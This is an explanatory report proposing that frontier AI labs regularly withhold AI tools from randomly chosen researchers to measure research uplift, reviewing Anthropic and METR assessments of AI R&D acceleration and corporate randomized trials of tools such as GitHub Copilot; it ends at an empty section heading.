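# Standing randomized withholding of AI tools from frontier lab researchers

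## What a standing withholding program is and why it is proposed

A standing withholding program lets an AI company measure how much its own AI tools speed up its research. On a fixed schedule, the company picks some of its researchers at random, switches off their AI tools for a set period, and compares their output with that of colleagues who kept the tools. The company uses this comparison to estimate the uplift, u, which is output with AI divided by output without it over the same time. A researcher who does twice as much in a week with AI as she would have without it has u = 2. "Standing" means that the withholding recurs, whereas an ordinary trial runs once.

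The method suits frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, because they use those models to build the next ones. If AI greatly speeds up that work, dangerous capabilities may arrive before safety research or governments are ready for them. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold for this speedup in the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The threshold is met if capabilities progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's automation of research plausibly explains the difference. Judging whether AI explains the difference requires some idea of how the work would have gone without it.

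### One round in the example lab

The worked numbers in this report are for an invented company, the example lab, which employs 600 researchers in 60 teams of ten. Once a month, the lab withholds AI from 30 of them for a week. Each of these periods is called a round. Twelve rounds a year add up to 360 person-weeks without AI, or 1.15% of the lab's 31,200 person-weeks of research time.

Shortly before a round, a computer draws 30 names from the list of 600. Every researcher has the same 5% chance, and no manager can add a name or strike one off. On Monday morning the lab suspends those 30 people's access to coding agents, chat assistants and whatever else the rules of the program cover. They are the withheld staff for that week; the other 570 are the comparison staff. Everyone carries on with the projects they already had. The lab records the output of all 600 in the same way, using measures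 that it fixed before the draw, such as finished experiments, or grades from reviewers who do not know which people had AI. A week later the 30 get their tools back, and an analyst divides the average output of the comparison staff by that of the withheld staff. If the averages are 9 units of work and 6, the round's estimate of u is 1.5. (The "unit" is a convenience here. Research output is hard to count, and a poor measure would spoil the result however well the lab ran the draw.)

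### Why chance has to do the choosing

Each researcher has two possible outputs in any week: Y₁ with AI and Y₀ without it. The uplift across the lab is the average of Y₁ divided by the average of Y₀. But a researcher either has AI in a given week or doesn't, so the lab can observe only one of her two outputs. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Comparing her week with AI to an earlier week without it doesn't solve the problem, because her project, her experience and the tools themselves have changed. The lab has to use other people's output to estimate the one it can't observe, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on how it chooses those people.

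Suppose half of the example lab's researchers are fast, producing 12 units a week with AI and 8 without, and the other half are slow, producing 6 with AI and 4 without. AI multiplies everyone's output by 1.5, but the lab can get a different answer if researchers choose for themselves whether to use it. If only the fast researchers use AI, the lab compares 12 with 4 and concludes that u is 3. If only the slow ones use it, the lab compares 6 with 8 and concludes that AI reduces output. More data from the same self-chosen groups would not correct either estimate.

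A random draw makes access to AI independent of researchers' traits. On average, the 30 withheld staff will include 15 fast researchers and 15 slow ones, the same proportion as the comparison staff, and the average results will be 6 for withheld staff and 9 for comparison staff. Unrecorded traits, such as motivation or having a project that is going well, also balance out on average. A single draw can still be lopsided. With 18 fast researchers and 12 slow ones among the withheld staff, the lab would find averages of 6.4 and about 9.0 and estimate u at 1.4. Such errors can go in either direction and shrink as rounds accumulate, whereas errors from self-selection remain. Randomization does not stop withheld staff from benefiting through colleagues who still have AI, which is a form of contamination.

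### What labs and outsiders know now

The simplest way to estimate uplift is to ask the staff. Anthropic used such a survey in its February 2026 Risk Report to argue that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. The company relied mainly on the answers of 16 employees because most of its tests of autonomous work had saturated, meaning that models scored too near the top for the tests to distinguish them. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined that argument in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

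The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so a respondent who saw almost no chance and one who put it at 45% would have given the same answer. Five of the 16 respondents first gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had grown more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR pointed out that following up only with people whose answers implied high risk could bias the results, though it had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. One of the five never answered the question directly, and in its original review METR faulted Anthropic for counting that missing answer as a no. Staff could also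 see from the survey's title and opening line that it would help to rule a risk level in or out. METR accepted that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but based this on outside evidence, such as its own tests and months of public use without incident.

Anthropic could fix most of these problems with finer answer options, neutral wording and a larger sample, all of which METR recommended. METR's remaining objection is harder to address. After running randomized trials with software developers, it doubts that people accurately report AI's effect on their work. A researcher who has used AI every day for a year has no recent week without it for comparison and has to imagine one. Polling all 600 people at the example lab instead of 16 would average out individual errors, but if they all misjudge the imagined week in the same direction, a larger sample would not correct the error.

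Staff figures also vary widely. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, responded to an earlier figure of 4x for the model Mythos. It argued that, read plainly, the figure meant Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and one in which technical staff had no AI at all but did four hours of work, of every kind, in each hour. The post called an uplift of that size very unlikely. The disagreement is about a workplace without AI, which neither side could observe.

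Counts of output can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each contributed about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period. The company added that this almost certainly overstated the true productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers AI's share of the company's AI research, how well people and monitoring systems oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic measured AI's share by sampling about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorting them into 542 categories at several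 levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated that kind of task on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. By August Claude "led" about 26% of the measured work, up from under 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and it ran none of it entirely on its own.

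This index describes who does the work but not how fast it gets done. Claude may lead a task that a person would have finished just as quickly. It may also lead tasks that no one would have done without it. In Brinsa's account, one Anthropic researcher told METR that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so colleagues skipped some experiments, and that they now try far more of them. The share of tasks Claude leads doesn't show whether those extra experiments are worth much. Another concern is that Claude itself did the grading.

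### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's methods. Between August 12 and October 29, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The team concluded that, on clearly defined tasks, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at roughly double the pace of the period between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and Brinsa notes that the team was not unanimous.

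The public part of the evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmark scores. On Anthropic's version, scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other defensible analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two possible explanations for that drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

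All of these numbers compare one period with another, so they show a speedup but not its cause. Anthropic changed in many ways between the two periods, and one employee interviewed by METR named hiring as probably the biggest factor. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

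The estimate of AI's effect depends heavily on that guess. If the pace really doubled and the 80% is a share of the added speed, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old rate, so AI multiplied progress by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. If the share were 50%, the factor would be 1.3. With the share at 80%, an overall acceleration of 1.3 would give a factor of 1.2, and an acceleration of 3 would give 2.1. These calculations also assume that AI gave no help before October 2025. The factors are for the progress of a whole lab, and Cotra argues that the uplift of individual researchers must be much larger to produce them.

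Readers cannot check the guess because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR reported that the company's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The terms of the study allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information, and allowed METR to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, says it also includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. A lab might find the result of a withholding round easier to release, since a single ratio shows how useful its tools are without revealing how it trains its models.

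Even people with access to the private evidence have disagreed. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. By Brinsa's account, the private version stated this less confidently, giving a central estimate just under two and allowing that the true figure might be higher. METR, which read both versions, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Whether research is twice as fast as it would be without AI depends on Y₀, and none of the published evidence contains an observation of Y₀ at Anthropic.

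### Who has proposed randomized trials

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) comes closest to proposing such an observation. It sets out fourteen metrics that companies, governments and outside groups could use to track the automation of AI research. Most require only records or questionnaires. Examples are headcount, the division of compute, staff surveys (metric 6) and the permissions that AI agents hold. Metric 2 is an experiment that gives the same AI research tasks to teams of humans alone, teams of humans working with AI under agreed rules, and AI systems alone. It reports how each group performs and the gaps between them.

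Uplift is the difference between the results of humans alone and humans with AI. If the AI-only group beats the mixed teams, people are no longer adding much on those tasks, which withholding tools from staff cannot show. Chan and colleagues rate the metric as moderately feasible, because skilled participants are expensive and the study needs rules for collaboration and matching sets of tasks. They suggest staff self-reports as a lighter but less objective substitute, though these raise the calibration problem again.

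They also name several weaknesses. Set tasks leave out much of what makes research hard, such as vague goals, long horizons and coordination between projects. The size of the gap depends on which tasks the organizers pick and how expert the participants are. Because human performance is difficult to reproduce, trials run at different times may not be comparable. A withholding program inside a lab avoids artificial tasks, since people stay on their own projects, and it draws its participants from the population that matters. However, their results are harder to compare than results on set tasks, because each researcher is doing different work.

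In its review of the February report, METR also listed randomized uplift trials among the kinds of evidence that could show whether AI research is likely to be automated before other dangerous fields.

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics, but none involves regularly withholding AI from a lab's own staff during their ordinary work. They ask for a regular schedule only for surveys and for reviews of defects in AI-generated work. Others may have suggested a standing withholding program, and a lab could be running one without saying so. Anthropic's September measurements do not include one. For now, the case for a standing program rests on reasoning and on trials run elsewhere.

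### What repetition adds to a single trial

A trial's result applies to the tools and staff of the weeks in which it ran, so at a frontier lab it goes out of date quickly. If Anthropic had run a careful trial in February 2026, when Claude led under 1% of its research work, the result would have been of little use in August, when Claude led 26%. Monthly rounds at the example lab would give a series of estimates instead. If u rose from 1.5 in January to 2 in June, the lab would know the new value and roughly how fast u was rising. With only a January trial, it would still be using 1.5 for the rest of the year. A series is also partly robust to a flawed measure of output. If the measure exaggerates AI's contribution by a constant proportion, every estimate of u is too high but the trend is still right. However, each monthly estimate is noisy because it rests on only 30 people.

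In every round, the researchers with AI tools and those without work in the same week, with the same colleagues, compute budget and deadlines. Hiring or a new cluster of chips may raise everyone's output, but neither can be mistaken for an effect of AI, as it can when an analyst compares 2026 with 2024. The ratio of the two groups' outputs also has no maximum, which matters now that Anthropic's task-based tests are saturating.

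The other advantage is that the method is ready before anyone needs it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further over the next year. If progress does accelerate, a lab that only then starts designing a trial will have to choose its measures while people are already arguing about the answer, and it will have no earlier rounds for comparison. A lab with a standing program will have already fixed its measures, and its staff will know the routine.

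A published schedule also lets outsiders see for themselves when a result is missing, as they would if the example lab published a figure every month and then skipped one. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion on it, and the public learned of this because METR disclosed it. Anthropic says it plans to embed independent evaluators who would monitor metrics such as those it published in September. Such evaluators could also hold the list of names and run the draw.

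## Companies that randomized their employees' access to AI tools

No frontier lab is known to have withheld AI from randomly chosen researchers, but several large companies have randomized which of their employees could use an AI tool. Usually one group got a new tool immediately while a control group waited for it. Most of these trials ran between 2022 and 2024, when the tools completed lines of code or summarized emails, so their estimates of productivity gains are out of date. A lab planning a standing program can learn more from how the trials went, especially how long the control groups were willing to wait.

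### Coding assistants at three companies

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analyzed trials of GitHub Copilot at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. At the time, Copilot suggested the next few lines of code as a developer typed. The companies ran the trials to decide how widely to adopt Copilot, and gave the researchers the data. The main outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week. A pull request is a batch of code changes submitted for review before it joins the main program.

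Microsoft emailed a random half of its 1,746 participating developers an invitation to sign up for Copilot. It randomized 616 of the developers individually and the rest in teams of about six. Accenture also offered training and asked managers to encourage their teams to use Copilot. The unnamed company invited everyone but randomized the order in which teams got their invitations.

| Company | Trial period | Developers | Take-up among those offered Copilot | Change in weekly pull requests for adopters (95% interval) |
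|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September 2022 to April 2023 | 1,746 | 8.5% after two weeks; 42.5% after reminders in February | 27% (2% to 53%) |
| Accenture | July to December 2023 | 320 | Just over 60% | 18% (−19% to 55%) |
| Unnamed company | September to October 2023 | 3,054 | Roughly 60–70% in the long run | 54% (−30% to 138%) |

Only the Microsoft interval excludes zero. Combining the three trials gives an increase of 26%, or u = 1.26, with an interval of 6% to 46%. That interval is wide even though the final sample had 4,867 developers. Pull requests are a noisy measure. At Microsoft, developers completed at least one pull request in only 37% of the weeks observed, and before the trial the standard deviation of the weekly count was about 1.7 times its average.

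More pull requests don't necessarily mean better software. At Accenture, the share of adopters' builds (attempts to turn code into a working program) that succeeded fell by about 17%. At Microsoft, it hardly changed, and reviewers approved a larger share of adopters' pull requests.

Microsoft had planned a longer trial, but by April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, developers in the control group had heard about AI coding tools and were asking for Copilot. Cui and colleagues add in their online appendix that some of the teams asking for it were working on AI-related products. Microsoft gave the whole control group access only weeks after many people in the other group had signed up in response to its February reminders. By January 2024, 64% of the former control group had adopted Copilot, compared with 76% of those invited first.

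Accenture's control group waited the planned five months and got access in December 2023. At the unnamed company, the last teams waited about six weeks. According to Cui and colleagues, the people running the trials had to persuade managers to postpone Copilot, and their success depended on the managers and on how important Copilot seemed. Because of this constraint, the unnamed company randomized the order of invitations instead of making a control group wait for the whole trial.

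Accenture also started an earlier trial in April 2023, but it laid off 42% of the participating developers that month and abandoned the trial. Microsoft then failed to log some of the Copilot use, so nobody knows which members of the control group started using it before October. The estimate for the 204 remaining developers is −39%, with an interval from below −100% to 33%. Including them lowers the combined estimate from 26% to 21%.

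### Correcting for people who ignore the tool

The companies randomized offers of Copilot, but the table gives the effect of adopting it. These effects differ when some people ignore the offer. Suppose a company offers a tool to 100 developers and keeps another 100 as a control group. Every developer completes 10 tasks a month without the tool and 12 with it, a gain of 20%. If only 40 of the first 100 use the tool, the group that received the offer averages 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 10 = 10.8 tasks. The control group averages 10, so the measured effect of the offer is 8%.

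To recover the effect of using the tool, an analyst divides the effect of the offer by the difference in take-up:

effect of use = (average output of those offered − average output of controls) ÷ (share using it among those offered − share using it among controls)

Here that is 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2 tasks, the correct answer. The formula also works when some controls use the tool. If 10 of them do, the control average rises to 10.2, the difference in output falls to 0.6, and the difference in take-up falls to 0.3, so the result is still 2.

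Low take-up diluted the Microsoft results a great deal. Over the first 29 weeks, Cui and colleagues found that being offered Copilot raised pull requests by 3.9%, and that adopting it raised them by 22.2%. Those figures imply an average take-up difference of about 18%, since most people who signed up did so late. The correction cannot remove the noise, because it multiplies the error along with the estimate. The interval for the offer runs from −4% to 11%, and the interval for adoption from −21% to 65%. At 18% take-up, the company would need about 32 times as many developers to match the precision it would get if everyone offered Copilot used it. (The 27% in the table comes from a longer period, in which Cui and colleagues gave more weight to weeks when the two groups differed most in their use.)

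The formula is valid only if an offer has no effect on people who never use the tool and one person's use doesn't change a colleague's output. Even then, the result applies only to people who adopt the tool because they were offered it. At Microsoft, those were the people who responded to an email, and they may have gained more or less from Copilot than their colleagues would have.

The same arithmetic can correct for people who break the rule in a withholding program. Suppose researchers at the example lab produce 9 units a week with AI and 6 without, and a fifth of the withheld staff go on using AI as usual. The withheld average is then 6.6, and the lab would estimate u at 9/6.6, or about 1.4. Dividing the difference of 2.4 units by the take-up difference of 0.8 gives 3 units, so the corrected output without AI is 6 and u is 1.5. The lab has to know who used AI to make this correction,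 and it could learn this from its access logs unless people turned to personal accounts. It also has to treat use as all or nothing, which doesn't fit someone who asks a chatbot two questions in a week.

### An office assistant at 66 firms

The results of a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot depend heavily on how a user is defined. The tool, which is separate from GitHub Copilot, summarizes emails and meetings and drafts documents. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Each firm could buy only 300 licenses at the time, and agreed to allocate at least 50 of them by lottery among workers it had recruited for the study. About half of these workers received a license.

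Over 90% of those workers tried Copilot at least once, but on average they used it in only 41% of weeks. Firm averages ranged from 6% to 75%. Workers with a license spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email (interval 0.9 to 1.7), from a starting average of 11.7 hours. For people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, the estimated reduction is 3.6 hours (2.7 to 4.4).

The larger number is the effect of a license divided by the difference in the share of regular users, which was about 36 percentage points. It probably overstates the benefit to regular users because it attributes the whole saving to them, and people who used Copilot now and then must have saved some time too. If anyone who tried the tool counts as a user, the estimate is only about 1.4 hours, but that averages regular users together with people who barely used it.

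The estimated saving also depended on how time was measured. An earlier report on the trial, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), covered 56 of the firms and put the saving from a license at 12 minutes a week. It counted only the time spent reading emails, about 2.8 hours a week. The later paper counted whole sessions of email work, including gaps of up to 15 minutes between messages. This broader measure raised the estimated saving about sixfold in minutes, but only from 7% to 11% as a share of the time counted.

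Neither report measured what the workers produced with the time they saved, and neither found a significant change in time spent in meetings. The earlier report found that licensed workers finished Word documents 6% sooner, whereas the later paper found a significant saving only for documents written with colleagues, which licensed workers finished about 14% sooner.

Firms promised to keep the lottery's allocation for six months. Five left early, and two others agreed to take part but never carried out the randomization. Some control workers obtained licenses anyway, and many could use ChatGPT. Dillon and colleagues don't say when the rest of the control group got access. According to the earlier report, most firms kept their highest-priority workers out of the study because anyone who entered had only a 50% chance of getting a license. The estimates therefore cover workers whose employers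 were willing to leave them without the tool.

### Trials that took away tools people already had

At Google, the control group gave up AI features that were already part of the software it used every day. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on 96 full-time engineers recruited in the summer of 2024. All of them received the same training and then the same programming task. The researchers told half to switch on three AI features, which completed code, adjusted pasted code and wrote code from plain-English requests, and told the other half to switch them off.

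Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average and those without took 114. After adjusting for seniority and other traits, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI cut the time by 21% (u = 1.27). The interval runs from 40% less time (u = 1.67) to 3% more (u = 0.97). Low take-up was not a problem, because the instructions determined who used AI. No one had reason to press for early access, since the control group went without the features for only one task.

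*The Cybernetic Teammate*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, describes an experiment at the household goods company Procter & Gamble. In one-day online workshops between May and July 2024, 791 employees proposed solutions to real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned each person to work alone or with a partner, and with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4. Experts who did not know which proposals had involved AI graded their quality.

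People working alone with AI scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than people working alone without it (interval 0.17 to 0.58). Compared with that second group, two-person teams without AI scored 0.24 higher (0.01 to 0.48) and teams with AI scored 0.39 higher (0.15 to 0.63). These scores can't be converted into u, because a difference in standard deviations doesn't show how many times better one proposal is than another. Many participants with access kept more than three quarters of the chatbot's sentences in their final proposals, while others kept none.

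About 80% of the people working alone already had access to ChatGPT at work, so for many in the control group the workshop meant a day without a tool they could normally use. To limit resentment, the organizers told participants only that each would get a personalized version of the workshop, and they gave out rewards separately within each group so that nobody without AI competed against people with it. A lab could not hide a week-long withdrawal of AI from its staff, but it could likewise judge staff without AI only against one another.

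Dell'Acqua and colleagues also asked participants whether their proposal would rank in the top 10%. Those with AI were 9 percentage points less likely to expect this than those working alone without it, although the proposals made with AI were better. People misjudged their own results here too, but they underrated their work with AI, whereas staff who praise their AI tools are usually suspected of overrating it.

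### Trials of newer tools

About one in five randomized trials that economists registered in the first half of 2026 involved AI, up from one in thirty less than four years earlier, according to *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), a note from the Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank. The planned AI trials last 11 months on average, long enough for AI companies to release more than three generations of models. CGD also questions what a control group means when people are adopting AI on their own. A trial may then compare the tool researchers provide with whatever tools the control group has found.

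Some recent trials involve AI agents, which do multi-step work with less direction. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes one at the Chinese company Alibaba. For 17 days in August 2024, 302 customer service workers supervised an agent that handled some of their online chats, while 345 others handled every chat themselves. Alibaba assigned the workers to the two groups by employee number and had two weeks of earlier data on all of them. It gave the agent to the control group the day after the trial ended.

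A larger trial covered thousands of sales and support employees at a technology firm. Bloom and Moore (2026) registered a study of it, *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, with the American Economic Association in May 2026 but have not posted results. The firm gave a random group a suite of AI tools, including an assistant that listens to calls and suggests what to say. The control group worked without the tools for several quarters of 2024 and 2025, and then the firm gave them to everyone. The firm put all the employees who dealt with a given customer in the same group.

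*Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) tested an agent that helps administrators manage access to computer systems. Because the participants were freelancers hired online, the trial provides little evidence about what employees will accept. All of them could use any other AI tool, so the trial measured what the agent added to other AI, which is less than the full effect of having AI.

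Central bank work is closer to research. *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (2026), policy analyst Rinehart's testimony to a US Senate committee, describes an experiment that randomized access to generative AI at the National Bank of Slovakia. He said the tool was especially helpful for nonroutine work that requires judgment and new ideas. That is some reason to expect gains in research too, but none of these trials involved researchers who hand whole projects to AI agents.

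### Delaying a tool and taking one away

When a company delays access to a tool, the control group carries on as before, with habits, skills and projects suited to working without AI. Employees who lose a tool they rely on have to return to methods they may not have used for a year, on projects they planned with AI in mind.

The two designs can give different answers for the same person. Suppose a developer completed 10 tasks a month before she had AI and now completes 13 with it. If she lost it tomorrow, she would complete 8, because she is out of practice and doesn't know the code that AI wrote for her. A delay would have measured u as 13/10, or 1.3, and removal would measure it as 13/8, or about 1.6. Bastani and colleagues found a loss of this kind in a study of nearly 1,000 high-school students, which Rinehart summarizes. Students with GPT-4 did better on practice problems, but after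 they lost access they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. This is evidence that the effect exists, but not a guide to its size in experienced researchers, who would probably forget less in a week than students fail to learn in a course.

Managers find it much easier to delay access to an AI tool than to take it away. Nobody loses anything they already have, and there is often an ordinary reason to make some people wait, such as the 300-license limit in the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial. Managers can also easily overlook how much AI use a delay prevents. About 870 Microsoft developers went without GitHub Copilot for 29 weeks, or roughly 25,000 person-weeks. The example lab would withhold AI for 360 person-weeks a year, about a seventieth of that. Microsoft could do this because few of those developers wanted Copilot yet, and it ended the delay when they began to ask for access.

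Removal affects fewer people for less time, but they notice it at once. A manager whose best engineer loses her AI agents a week before a deadline can see the trial delaying her work. In the trials at Google and Procter & Gamble, the control groups gave up existing tools for no more than a working day. These company trials don't show whether staff at a frontier lab, who depend on AI far more than Google's engineers did in 2024, would accept repeated week-long removals. Online companies withhold new features from some customers for months, but those customers seldom know what they are missing.

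Managers would also ask for exemptions. Firms in the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial left out their most valued workers because each would have had a 50% chance of going without the tool, even though they had never used it. If the example lab let managers do the same, its estimate of u would cover only the people it could most easily spare. The lab prevents this by not letting managers strike names from the list, though this would anger some of them.

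Once everyone at a lab has AI tools, the lab can measure the full value of u only by removing AI from people who already use it. The lab could delay each new model for a random group, but that group would still have the previous model. If the old model gives u = 1.5 and the new one gives u = 1.8, the delay would measure only the ratio between them, 1.2.

### What carries over to research staff

Much of these trials' routine methods would work at a lab. Cui and colleagues and Dillon and colleagues both used records that the companies' software already kept, so participants had no extra forms to fill in. Both also had months of data on each person from before the trial. Comparing people with their own earlier output removes much of the variation caused by consistent differences in how much people produce. A lab should also log everyone's AI use throughout, even if a round goes wrong, since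 Accenture's first trial might have been more useful with complete records.

Counting output is harder because pull request rates depend on the kind of work. Before the trial, developers at Microsoft completed 0.86 pull requests per week and those at Accenture completed 0.13, partly because Accenture's developers change their clients' live software and each change goes through more checks. Rates can differ as much between teams inside a lab. A researcher who normally submits code every day may have wasted a week in which they made no pull requests, but one who is spending three weeks on a single training run may have had an excellent week.

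The example lab also has a smaller sample. It withholds AI from only 30 people at a time, while the coding trials had thousands of developers and still produced a wide interval. But nearly everyone at the lab uses AI, so switching it off would create a much larger difference in use than Microsoft's emails did, which would make an effect easier to detect. The effect may also be larger. Other things being equal, detecting a doubling of output takes about a fifteenth as many people as detecting a 26% gain.

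The tools have improved so much that the old estimates can't be used to estimate u at a frontier lab today. The Copilot of 2023 suggested lines of code for a developer to accept or reject, whereas Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's measured research work by August 2026. It is also unclear which staff would lose most without AI. Cui and colleagues found larger gains among junior developers and new hires. In the Google experiment, Paradis and colleagues found that senior engineers may have gained more, but the difference was not statistically significant. METR asked experienced developers to do some of their own tasks without AI, which is closer to the situation of a lab's staff.

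The early trials also studied people whose colleagues mostly didn't use the new tool. The typical worker in the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial had one close colleague with a license, and Dillon and colleagues saw changes mainly in work that people could reorganize by themselves, such as email. A frontier lab has already reorganized its teams around AI. If one researcher loses her agents for a week, her colleagues keep theirs, and the team still divides its work in ways that depend on agents.

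## What happened when developers were asked to work without AI

The closest precedent for a standing program is a pair of METR trials in which experienced programmers did some of their own work without AI. The participants were open-source developers who volunteered, so METR could pay them but could not tell them what to do. The first trial gave a clear result that surprised almost everyone. In the second, so many developers stayed out or withheld tasks that METR does not trust the result.

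### The first trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged about 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new code. Between February and June 2025, each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, split them into pieces of two hours or less where possible, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then tossed a simulated coin to decide whether the developer could use AI on that task.

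On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI. They recorded their screens, reported their hours and earned $150 an hour. Each developer worked under both conditions, as in a crossover design, so the result could not be skewed by a fast developer working under only one.

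The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (u = 0.84). The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with 34 economists predicting an average cut of 39% and 54 machine learning specialists predicting 38%.

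Becker and colleagues got the 19% from a regression that uses the forecasts to adjust for difficulty:

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, A is 1 if the coin flip came up for allowing AI and 0 if not, and ε is noise. β is the average difference in log time between tasks with and without AI allowed that had the same forecast, and e^β − 1 converts it to a percentage. A β of about 0.17 means tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Without adjusting for the forecasts, the difference in average times was 34%, because the tasks with AI allowed were, by chance, slightly harder. Developers were wrong about AI's effect, but their forecasts were still useful for this adjustment because they could tell long tasks from short ones. The example lab could use the same method by asking all 600 researchers, before each draw, what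 they expect to finish that week.

The screen recordings give some idea of why AI slowed people down. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. They also had far more knowledge of their projects than the models had. One participant later wrote that getting an agent to do repetitive work felt like a game and was more fun than doing it by hand, but he didn't think it was faster.

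Few developers used AI when asked not to. Of 54 labelled recordings of work meant to be done without AI, three showed the developer using it, at least once apparently by accident. The researchers had already removed one developer from the study for widespread cheating.

The 19% figure is long out of date as a measure of u, and Becker and colleagues warned at the time against applying it to other settings or later models. But the gap between what people believed and what happened is still the best reason to doubt staff estimates. The developers could still tell roughly which tasks suited AI, since it did not slow them down on the third of tasks where they had forecast the largest savings. This meant they were also able to keep those tasks out of the draw.

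One participant wrote afterwards that he had not submitted tasks that seemed too important or too daunting to risk doing without AI. He also left out large, open-ended projects, which were hard to describe in advance, although AI might have helped most with those.

### The second trial

METR began the experiment again in August 2025 to see how the effect was changing. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes what went wrong. Ten of the original 16 developers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. METR used the coin toss as before, but the pay fell to $50 an hour. By then many developers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

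| Group | Start of trial | Change in time with AI (interval) | u (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 original developers | February 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| 10 returning developers | August 2025 | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| 47 new developers | August 2025 | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero. METR (2026) thinks AI was likely helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it bases this on conversations with participants and treats the trial as very weak evidence of the size of the change.

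### Who and what stayed out

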